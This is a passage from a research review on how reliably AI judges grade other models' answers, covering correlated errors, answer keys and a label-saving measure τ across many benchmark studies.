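The answer therefore depends on the task. The AI researcher Jason Wei compares tasks in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He groups BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, with sudoku as hard to solve but easy to check. Finding an answer may mean browsing hundreds of websites, but a direct search can often show whether a proposed answer meets the conditions in the question. He also includes a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly see that it works. That example is weaker, since a layperson would not notice a security hole or a fault that appears only under heavy traffic.

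For tasks in the middle, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or writing data-processing code, checking takes about as much work as solving. At the other end, checking takes longer. Fact-checking an essay can take more time than writing it, and a new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, takes seconds to propose but years to test.

Wei also points out that preparation can make answers easier to check than to find. An answer key makes checking the final answer to a competition problem trivial, and good test cases do the same for some programming problems. Sometimes preparation helps with only some of the answers. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will settle many answers, but someone still has to look up the rest. Preparation often takes expert work, which should be counted against the labels it saves. It is most worthwhile when the same tasks will be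 used to evaluate many models.

*Rethinking Verifiability* separates two kinds of extra material a checker might get. Auxiliary information is anything people know how to produce from the problem and the proposed answer, such as a critique or a set of test cases inferred from the instructions. In principle, the problem and answer already determine everything it shows about correctness, but it can save the checker a lot of computation. Privileged information, such as an answer key, is something people don't know how to produce from the problem and answer, and it can make a check possible where none was known.

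Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He observes that most benchmarks so far have been easy to check and that AI has since solved them. If he is right, scores will rise fastest on the tasks where judges have the greatest advantage. Judges will then also need to be most accurate on those tasks, because the accuracy they need rises with the model's score.

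### One correct answer or many

The number of correct answers also matters. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare three abilities by imagining a perfect version of each:

- a generator, which produces a correct answer to a question;
- a verifier, which decides whether a given answer is correct;
- a discriminator, which picks the correct answer from a list that contains exactly one.

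A verifier can do the discriminator's job by testing each option in turn. A discriminator can't do the verifier's job, because it relies on one option being right and a verifier may have only a single wrong answer to judge. Discriminating can be very easy. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options without the questions, and it chose correctly 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA.

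If a question has only one correct answer, a generator can also verify by producing the answer and comparing it with the one it was given. This is the re-solving method from the MMLU experiments. A verifier can generate only by trying candidates one at a time, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the answer's length. Generating is therefore at least as hard as verifying, and much harder if P and NP differ.

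This argument fails when a question has many correct answers. The given answer may differ from the generator's and still be right, so comparing the two no longer settles whether an answer is correct. Generating a correct answer also becomes easier. If a fraction f of all possible outputs is correct, random guessing succeeds after 1/f attempts on average, which is 20 attempts when one output in 20 is correct. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit, but it can be hard to say exactly where its edge is.

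Their example is the task of producing two networks with different structures. Anyone can draw two networks with different numbers of connections, but it is much harder to decide whether two arbitrary networks are the same one with the points relabelled. But a task with many correct answers can still be easy to check. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and the last digit shows whether a number is odd.

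The paper also measured the three abilities in Qwen models of several sizes, on competition mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Discrimination was far more accurate than the other two, which had similar accuracy, and smaller models were worse at verifying. These results suggest little advantage in checking, but a model got credit for verification only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one, which is harder than grading a single answer.

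### What "easier" has to mean

"Easier to check" can mean that checking takes less computation, that it takes less time or money, or that the checker makes fewer mistakes. The theory of NP is about computation, and Wei's examples are mostly about time. Of these, only mistakes affect label savings, because the formula for τ contains the score b and the judge's p and q but no measure of effort. Two judges with the same p and q save the same number of labels per verdict, even if one takes a second and the other takes a day. Cost still determines how many verdicts a developer can afford.

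When judges are cheap to run, a developer can sometimes improve accuracy by collecting several verdicts on each output. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) models how much this helps when judges of the same kind share blind spots. Suppose no judge can detect 20% of the evaluated model's errors, each judge independently catches half of the rest, and each wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs. If an output fails when any judge flags it, one judge misses 60% of the errors and five judges miss 22.5%. Adding more judges can't reduce the share of missed errors below 20%, and it increases false alarms. For a model that scores 90%, going from one judge to five raises τ only from 1.4 to 1.8.

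A yes-or-no check on a fact needs only a one-word verdict, but it can still be unreliable. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could recognize a fact before they could state it. The reliability of a check depends on the wrong answers it has to catch, because "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London". When the researchers later trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

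A judge like that might grade 1,000 answers about facts that change over time. The evaluated model gets 900 right, and 60 of its 100 wrong answers are out of date. The judge accepts every correct answer and all 60 outdated ones, and rejects the 40 that were never true. Its agreement is 94% and the model's score is 90%, but τ is only 1.6. If just 10 of the wrong answers were out of date, the same judge would have a τ of 9.1. The verdicts cost the same in both cases. Running the judge again would not help, because it has learned both the current and the outdated answers as true.

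## How well AI judges check answers without help

Many AI judges are given only the question and the answer they have to grade, with no answer key and no way to run code or look anything up. How many labels such a judge saves depends on how it reaches its verdict. Often it works out its own answer and compares the two.

### Judging by solving the question again

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A slightly weaker judge grades it by solving the same questions and gets 650 right, all of them among the model's 700. The judge accepts 650 of the 700 correct answers, so p is about 93%, and wrongly rejects the other 50 because its own answers to those questions are wrong.

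The result depends on the 300 questions that both models get wrong. If their wrong answers never match, the judge rejects all 300 and q is 100%. The accepted pile then contains only correct answers, the rejected pile contains 50 correct and 300 incorrect ones, and τ is 4.9, a saving of about four fifths of the expert labels. But if the two models give the same wrong answer on 180 of the 300 questions, the judge accepts those 180, and q falls to 40% and τ to 1.2.

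| Share of the model's wrong answers that the judge also gives | q | Agreement | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 4.9 |
| 13% | 87% | 91% | 2.7 |
| 33% | 67% | 85% | 1.7 |
| 42% | 58% | 82% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 77% | 1.2 |

The agreement is above the model's score of 70% in every row, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. But the label saving still drops below a factor of two once the judge shares about a quarter of the model's wrong answers.

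The example also favors the judge by assuming that it is right only where the model is right. If their successes were unrelated, the judge would wrongly reject 245 correct answers instead of 50, and τ would be only 1.6 even if the two never gave the same wrong answer.

### How often wrong answers coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's leaderboard, HELM, has answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions. The other, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has answers from 349 models to about 12,000 questions. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

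When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choices would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42% and the chance rate was 13%. These four percentages are the non-zero rates in the table above. In the worked example, replacing random mistakes with the measured overlap lowers τ from 1.7 to 1.2 when questions have four options, and from 2.7 to 1.5 when most have ten.

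The averages probably understate the overlap in mistakes for the pairs of models that matter for frontier evaluation, because more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data predicts an overlap of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. At that rate, τ in the worked example is about 1.1.

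Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. After accounting for accuracy, sharing a company adds about two points to the overlap in two models' wrong answers on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. In one unusual case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

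They then tested re-solving directly, using the most accurate model from each company as a judge and its answers as the key. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted the wrong answers they shared. This effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models because a re-solving judge can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. Debiasing removes such errors from the average but leaves τ low. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge-model pair against true labels, because the size of the error varies by pair.

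Open-ended questions allow more possible wrong answers, so the overlap there may be smaller. The lower rate on the leaderboard with more options is consistent with this, although the two leaderboards also cover different models. But 42% is more than three times the chance rate, so the limited number of options explains only part of the overlap. Newer models show a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for past values of the S&P 500 stock index. Both were right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions at over twice the chance rate, counting all shared failures whether or not the wrong answers matched.

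### Checking a worked solution

A judge usually sees the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so it could find a mistake without solving the problem. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test of how well this works. The test used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, and each of these 15 models judged solutions from all 15. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 in natural-language reasoning.

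Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty as the average success rate across models. For judging, they picked eight solutions per model and problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible. Balancing the sample does not distort p and q, because each is a rate among only correct or only incorrect solutions. The judge saw the problem and the solution, wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

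**Difficulty mainly affects p.** Judges accepted more of the correct solutions as the problems got easier, while q followed no clear pattern. The cause again seems to be that judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, even with a full solution to inspect. In one problem about swapping coloured balls between two bags, the small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly found a probability of 1/3, but GPT-4o, as the judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections contained a solving mistake of its own. This figure is approximate because another model, GPT-4.1-mini, did the counting.

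**The strength of the evaluated model mainly affects q.** In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. This drop in q appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge, while p rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues measured q only on problems where every model had produced at least one incorrect solution, to rule out the possibility that stronger models were harder to judge simply because they fail only on harder problems.

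Their explanation is that weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic or a basic fact wrong, or never giving a final answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was asked for the probability that two primes chosen at random from the first six have an even sum. It correctly said that the sum is odd if exactly one of them is 2, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. A judge can reject this without knowing the right answer. Strong models more often overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, so nothing in the text looks wrong. GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 incorrect solutions for visible mistakes and found fewer in those from stronger models.

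This is a good reason not to measure q on an older model's errors and assume it holds for a newer one. The low q for Qwen3-32B also limits the label savings. Since ρ² can't exceed the smaller of p and q, a q of 17% means τ can be at most 1.2, whatever the model's score. If the model scored 80% and the judge accepted 97% of its correct solutions, τ would be 1.06. For Llama-3.1-8B, with an assumed score of 50% and a p of 85%, the same judge would have a τ of about 1.4.

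Zhou and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests with two other judging prompts, one of which had the judge solve the problem first, and with a larger judge of 235 billion parameters. Both patterns remained in these tests and with two judges that reason at length before answering, although those two judges caught more errors on easier problems.

**Solving ability matters, but unevenly.** Averaged over all problems, the models that solved more problems also judged better, in nearly a straight line. Splitting the mathematics problems by difficulty gives a more complicated picture:

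- On hard problems, judging levels off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one such group and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy (the average of p and q) of about 70%.
- On problems of medium difficulty, judging improves steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points. A judge can know the right method and still overlook a subtle error in someone else's work.

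A balanced accuracy (BA) of 70% is too low for large label savings. Because ρ² is at most 2·BA − 1, τ can be at most about 1.7 at that accuracy, and it can reach 2 only if balanced accuracy is at least 75%.

On hard natural-language questions, some judges did worse than chance. Many of these questions have three options. A judge that re-solves such a question and gets it wrong always rejects the correct answer, and it accepts another model's wrong answer about half the time. Its p is then zero and its q is about 50%, so its balanced accuracy is about 25%.

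A better judge also helps less when the evaluated model is strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and found that their values of q converged as the evaluated model improved. When grading the strongest model in natural-language reasoning, both judges caught fewer than half of the errors, and Qwen caught more than GPT-4o. Because q was below 50% for both, neither judge could reach a τ of two there.

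Checking took less work than solving. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens (word fragments) to judge a solution and 482 to write one. Verdicts therefore take less computation, but this does not raise τ.

### Steps and whole proofs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result on much harder problems. They collected 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions, mostly proofs. Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, graded all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

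Each of the three models then judged the steps of its own solutions, without the official solutions that the human graders had. On all but a few problems, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues infer that a judge may not need to be as powerful as a frontier model to reliably identify that model's errors.

The inference may be right, but this comparison is weak support for it. A higher rate only means that the judge beats one that approves every step without reading it, which is easy when 42% of the steps are wrong. Across all three models' solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.5% of the correct steps and rejected 43.7% of the incorrect ones. It therefore judged about 75% of the steps correctly, well above the 58% from approving everything, but its τ for estimating the share of correct steps is only about 1.35.

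A judge's accuracy on steps is also a poor guide to its accuracy on whole answers, because a proof is correct only if every step is. If a model makes its only mistake in the last of ten steps, a judge that approves all ten is right about nine of them and wrong about the proof. The score of the model being graded also depends heavily on whether steps or whole solutions are counted. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than half of its steps correctly, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

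Finally, a model that judges its own work is as strong as the model it evaluates, but label savings at the frontier depend on how well a weaker judge catches a stronger model's errors. On that question, the benchmark's results match those of Zhou and colleagues. All three judges most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 was poor at finding errors in the other two models' solutions.

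Pandit and colleagues also report p and q for whole solutions, counting a solution as accepted only if the judge approved every step. Their rates are consistent with 42 of the 200 solutions being correct, a score of 21%. The next table uses these numbers to calculate τ for six of the 29 judges they tested.

| Judge | p | q | Agreement | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 92% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 88.5% | 1.8 |
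| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% | 81.5% | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 77% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 67% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 20% | 36.5% | 1.04 |

Because so few solutions are correct, a judge that rejected all of them would agree with the experts 79% of the time. GPT-5 clearly beats that and is the only judge of the 29 with a τ above two. But it was also the best solver of the three, so this is not a case of a weaker judge grading a stronger model. Pooling the three models' solutions also makes the judges look better. More than a third of the solutions came from Claude Sonnet 4, and nearly all of those were wrong. Recognizing them as wrong would not help estimate the score of a single strong model.

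The result for gpt-oss-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, is more encouraging. It would still save about a third of the labels on this pool. A typical solution took the human experts 90 minutes to grade and another 63 minutes to review, so saving a third of 100 labels would save about 85 hours of work.

The weaker judges erred mainly by accepting work they should have rejected. Pandit and colleagues examined Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance with a q of 47% on whole solutions. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an equation held in general but showed it for only one input. The human graders marked the step as incorrect, while Seed-OSS-36B approved it without mentioning the gap.

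### Questions the judge cannot solve

Earlier tests suggested that a judge fails on the questions it can't answer itself. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo grade its own answers and those of Claude 3 Opus on three mathematics competitions and on zebra puzzles. In a zebra puzzle, a list of clues determines who has which hobby, food and nationality. The final answer is only one of these details, given as a single word, so it lacks the full arrangement that would make it easy to check.

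GPT-4-Turbo solved 38% of the zebra puzzles and misjudged 42% of its own answers, so it would have made fewer errors by rejecting every answer. Across the four tasks and two models, the judge made more errors in five of the eight cases than it would have by always accepting or always rejecting, whichever was better. The true score, the judged score and the judge's error rate determine p and q, and the resulting τ is between about 1.0 and 1.6 in all eight cases.

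White and colleagues call the study preliminary, and its samples were small. The percentages for one competition, the AIME, are consistent with a sample of only 29 questions. The researchers say a prompt written for judging hard problems might do better, and they do not expect the same failure on problems whose answers are easy to check.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* on the same idea, that a model will struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones if it can't answer the question consistently. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This gave 350 pairs of answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge had to pick the correct answer from each pair, and saw the pair in both orders so that favoring the first or second answer would not count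 as skill. Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

That result is striking for a comparison task, but Tan and colleagues deliberately chose questions at the edge of GPT-4o's ability. They dropped those it always got right or always got wrong, so their pairs show how judges do on the hardest part of a test. An ordinary evaluation also contains many questions the judge can answer easily, so the judge's overall agreement would be higher.

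Models that reason at length before answering have since become much better judges. On the Hard2Verify proofs, GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way, caught 20% of the incorrect solutions, while the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 caught 76% and 94%. More reasoning by the same model also helps. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for judging steps rose from 61 to 75. This score is an average of p and q that penalizes a large difference between them.

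When gpt-oss-20B instead judged the steps up to 16 times at low effort, the majority verdict was hardly better than a single one. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the judge has to work through a proof in order, so several hurried readings can't replace a careful one. The same result would occur if the judge missed the same errors each time.

In reasoning models, the ability to judge answers is still tied to the ability to solve problems. Pandit and colleagues note that their ranking of judges roughly follows the models' ability to solve very hard problems, and suggest that judging may require some solving ability. The models being graded have also learned to reason, so they no longer make the surface errors that weaker judges rely on. GPT-5's 94% is a large advance over the judges of 2024, but GPT-5 is about as strong as the best model it graded.

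### Recognizing facts

Besides their experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues tested current models on real facts that differ in how much has been written about them: stock index values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They asked the models for each fact, then asked whether the correct value was right and whether an altered one was.

GPT 5.4 was clearly better at checking the scores of basketball games from around 2013 than at recalling them. It recalled about 50% of the scores, but accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. If it judged a model that also scores 50%, its grades would be right 84% of the time, so it would make about a third as many errors as the model. Even so, τ would be only 1.9. With the same acceptance and rejection rates, τ would fall to 1.5 if the evaluated model scored 80%,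 and to 1.3 if it scored 90%.

Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers made the wrong answers by altering correct ones. A model being evaluated makes its own mistakes, and the judge may share them. The gap between recall and recognition exists only for facts with moderate coverage. Models often fail at both tasks when a fact is obscure and do well at both when it is well known.

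More reasoning helped a lot with proofs, but it did not improve recall or overall accuracy in checking. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept any proposed answer, correct or not. Smaller versions of the models had a similar weakness, since they lost more of their ability to reject incorrect statements than to accept correct ones. A developer who chooses a small model to save money on verdicts may therefore reduce q in particular.

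Davidson and colleagues also tested current models on answers that were true at another time, using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. They asked whether a given song held a given rank in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A q measured with random wrong answers would therefore be too high for an evaluated model whose typical mistake is to be off by a week.

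## Judges given the correct answer

Unaided judges make many of their mistakes because they have to solve the question before grading it. A reference answer, or key, removes that step. Suppose a physics problem asks for a speed, the key gives 17.3 metres per second, and the evaluated model answers 62.3 kilometres per hour. A judge that cannot solve the problem can still convert the units and accept the answer.

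When the judge has the correct answer, its error rate depends mainly on how hard it is to compare the model's answer with the correct one, and much less on how hard the problem is. A judge that can solve only 40% of the problems might still compare answers correctly 99% of the time, which gives a τ of 9.7 for a model that scores 90%. Having the correct answer also stops the judge from accepting a wrong answer merely because it would have given the same one.

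### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an answer key helps a judge. The researchers collected 1,200 responses by giving 200 questions to six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o. Forty of the questions were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and the other 160 were new ones about business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each response against a human-written reference answer and marked it incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus.

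Five of the models then judged the responses under three conditions: with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, and with the human reference. The table shows their agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last two columns cover only the questions the judge had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | No reference | Own reference | Human reference | Own reference, failed questions | Human reference, failed questions |
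|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The human reference raised agreement to between 0.55 and 0.72 on questions the judges had failed, while their own references helped little. It generally made no significant difference on questions they had answered correctly. The human reference therefore helps mainly on questions that are hard for the judge, where a weaker judge most needs help grading a stronger model.

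With a human reference, the small Qwen model graded better than GPT-4o did with its own reference (0.63 against 0.52), but GPT-4o did better when the judges had to pick the better of two responses (0.64 against 0.56). Llama 3.3 70B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o, yet it was the better judge when both had the human reference.

Kappa (κ) never exceeds the correlation between verdict and label, so when κ is positive, τ is at least 1/(1 − κ²). This lower bound is 1.4 for GPT-4o with its own reference, 1.7 for Qwen with the human reference and 2.6 for Llama with the human reference. These figures come from the pooled responses of all six models, so the value for any single model could differ.

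A good reference need not be written by a person. GPT-4o's answers, when people had confirmed they were correct, worked about as well as human-written references. Kappa was 0.61 with the GPT-4o answers and 0.69 with the human references, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Matching short answers

Agreement is much higher when the key is a single short answer. The evaluated model answers a question in its own words, without seeing any answer options, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as the key. Chandak and colleagues call this method answer matching.

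They first tested it on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions whose answers a program can check. The evaluated model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved about half of these problems. The table gives each method's agreement with the program as Scott's π, a measure similar to kappa that guarantees the same minimum τ.

| Method | Scott's π | Guaranteed τ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the key | 0.98 | 25 |
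| Qwen3-1.7B with the key | 0.97 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the key | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-1.7B with the answer key was a far more accurate judge than DeepSeek-V3 without it, even though DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 400 times as many parameters. Multiple choice did worst because the evaluated model often picked the right option for a question it could not answer without seeing the options.

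For questions with answers in words, Chandak and colleagues hand-graded 800 responses from four frontier models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the answer key, larger DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and small Qwen3 models came close. Without the key, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini were less accurate, and more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

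Removing the options also lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by over 20%, leaving the best models at about 60%. At that level, a judge can be less accurate and still save labels. The method added little cost, and because models write longer responses when they see options, the whole evaluation cost no more than a multiple-choice one.

These results apply only to questions with one correct answer. To get such questions, the researchers had to discard more than half of the originals, many of which made sense only with their answer options. The remaining questions were more heavily scientific and technical.

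The contrast with *No Free Labels* also reflects what the judge had to compare. That paper counted a long response as incorrect if it contained any mistake, and even the three analysts were unanimous only 54% of the time.

### Grading proofs with the official solution

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 18 models on all 1,051 problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, and on 5,255 altered versions. They deliberately gave the graders the reference answer and solution, while the tested models saw only the problem. Hao and colleagues argue that a model too weak to solve a Putnam problem can still check an attempt against a known solution.

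The main grader, GPT-4o, is a good test of the argument because it solved only 6.5% of the original problems but graded models as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 78.4%. People checked a random tenth of the grades and found precision and recall above 97%. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that were correct, and recall is the true positive rate p.

If the same precision and recall held for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, τ would be at least 3.9. The check covered all the models together, so it doesn't establish this. Their average score on the original problems was only 28%, and at that average these figures would give a τ of about 12. Precision could well be lower for the strongest models, whose mistakes are harder to see.

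About three quarters of the original problems ask for a proof. An official proof helps the judge less than a final number would, because a correct attempt may take a different route that the judge then has to follow. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each agreed with GPT-4o on at least 49 of 50 solutions, so the grades do not depend on one company's model, but all three could still miss the same subtle gap in a proof.

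### Wrong keys

A judge that follows the key faithfully repeats its errors. Suppose a share k of the keys is wrong, equally often on questions the evaluated model gets right and wrong, and the model never makes the same mistake as the key. A judge that compares perfectly rejects every correct answer to an item with a wrong key. Its p is then 1 − k and its q is 100%, so its agreement with the truth can't exceed 1 − kb. The formula for ρ² gives

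τ = b + (1 − b)/k

| Share of wrong keys | τ at a score of 50% | τ at 75% | τ at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5 | 25.8 | 10.9 |
| 5% | 10.5 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

If one in ten reference answers is wrong, the label savings for a model that scores 90% fall below a factor of two, however good the judge is.

Real keys can be much worse than that. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. At that error rate, τ for a model scoring 75% could be at most 1.4 under the same assumptions. It could be even lower in practice, because a key written by a model may contain the same mistake as the evaluated model's answer, which the judge would then accept.

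The researchers also deliberately wrote plausible but wrong references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.21 with these references, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question.

Hard benchmarks can end up with many wrong answer keys because they favor questions that current models fail. *ATLAS* (2025), a set of about 800 science problems from Shanghai AI Laboratory, kept only problems that leading models solved in at most 40% of ten attempts. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts, also used current models as a filter. A problem with a wrong key passes such a filter easily because correct answers are marked wrong. If 5% of submitted problems have wrong keys and all of them pass, along with 30% of the other problems, about 15% of the surviving keys are wrong. To catch such errors,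 *ATLAS* sent each surviving problem to three anonymous experts.

Debiasing corrects the average error from wrong keys only if the experts who label the audit sample don't rely on the same keys. The human graders in *No Free Labels* and in the answer-matching study could see the keys, so the two studies show how well judges apply a key but are weaker evidence of how often the key is right.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

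Judges can disagree about complicated answers even when they have a correct answer key. More than half of the problems in *ATLAS* have several parts, and an answer may be a formula, a list of chemicals or a short explanation. One of its judges, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 21.7% of the problems itself and gave GPT-5 a score of 42.9%. Weaker judges with a key are therefore already grading stronger models, although the scores alone don't show how accurate this judge is.

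A comparison with another judge suggests that the choice of judge matters. Using the same keys, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored four models 2.2 to 5.3 points lower than GPT-OSS-120B did. Among o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, o3 ranked first when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge and last when Qwen was.

*ATLAS* also sorted 200 explanations judges gave for marking answers wrong. In 11% of them, the judge objected that the answer differed from the key in format, structure or functional form. Some of these answers may have been correct, since a formula can often be written in several equivalent ways. If all of them were correct, and the same share applied to GPT-5, its true score would be about 49% and the judge's p about 87%. Even then, τ would be 4.5 if the judge made no other mistakes.

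Judges given the correct answer outperform simple text comparison. In *No Free Labels*, the best automatic measure of similarity to the reference reached a kappa of 0.38 when choosing between two responses. The weakest judge given the same reference reached 0.50, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.87.

### Judges that overrule the key

A judge may also ignore the key when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct keys with wrong ones and instructing 13 judges to grade by the key they were shown. An answer that matched the wrong key should therefore count as correct.

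GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false key was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when the false key was plausible. The main error was rejecting answers that clearly matched the key. Larger models were not reliably better, but newer reasoning models were. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

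Prompting helped only partly. A more direct instruction to follow the key reduced GPT-4o's loss with random keys from 48.7 to 34.1 points on the science questions. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because it then gave more weight to its own beliefs.

These tests used false keys, but an evaluation depends on the judge following true keys that it disagrees with. In one relevant experiment, the researchers took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the true key, and compared grading by the true key with grading by the judge's answer. Accuracy was nearly the same. The judges therefore seem to have followed true keys that contradicted them, perhaps because a model's beliefs are weaker on questions it gets wrong. The high agreement on failed questions in *No Free Labels* also suggests this.

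*Task Matters* (2025) is more pessimistic. It also found that GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge when grading, and it suggests that the problem might be worse with GPT-5.2. But that suggestion is based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks, so the direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence.

A judge is sometimes right to overrule the key. Krumdick and colleagues found cases in which a judge noticed that a reference was wrong and graded the response correctly. A developer who trains or instructs a judge to always follow the key loses this occasional protection.

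### Incomplete and evasive answers

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether judges notice when a response agrees with the answer key but leaves out part of it. The incomplete responses were made by keeping only the first half of each answer list in ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers.

GPT-4.1's ability to recognize incomplete responses depended heavily on which text it split into claims. It recognized 16% of them when it split the response into claims and looked for each one in the reference, and 87% when it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the response. If incomplete answers count as incorrect, the evaluated model scores 80% and all its mistakes are omissions, switching to the second prompt would raise τ from about 1.05 to 5.5. Checking the reference's claims used 28 to 29% more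 tokens than a general grading prompt.

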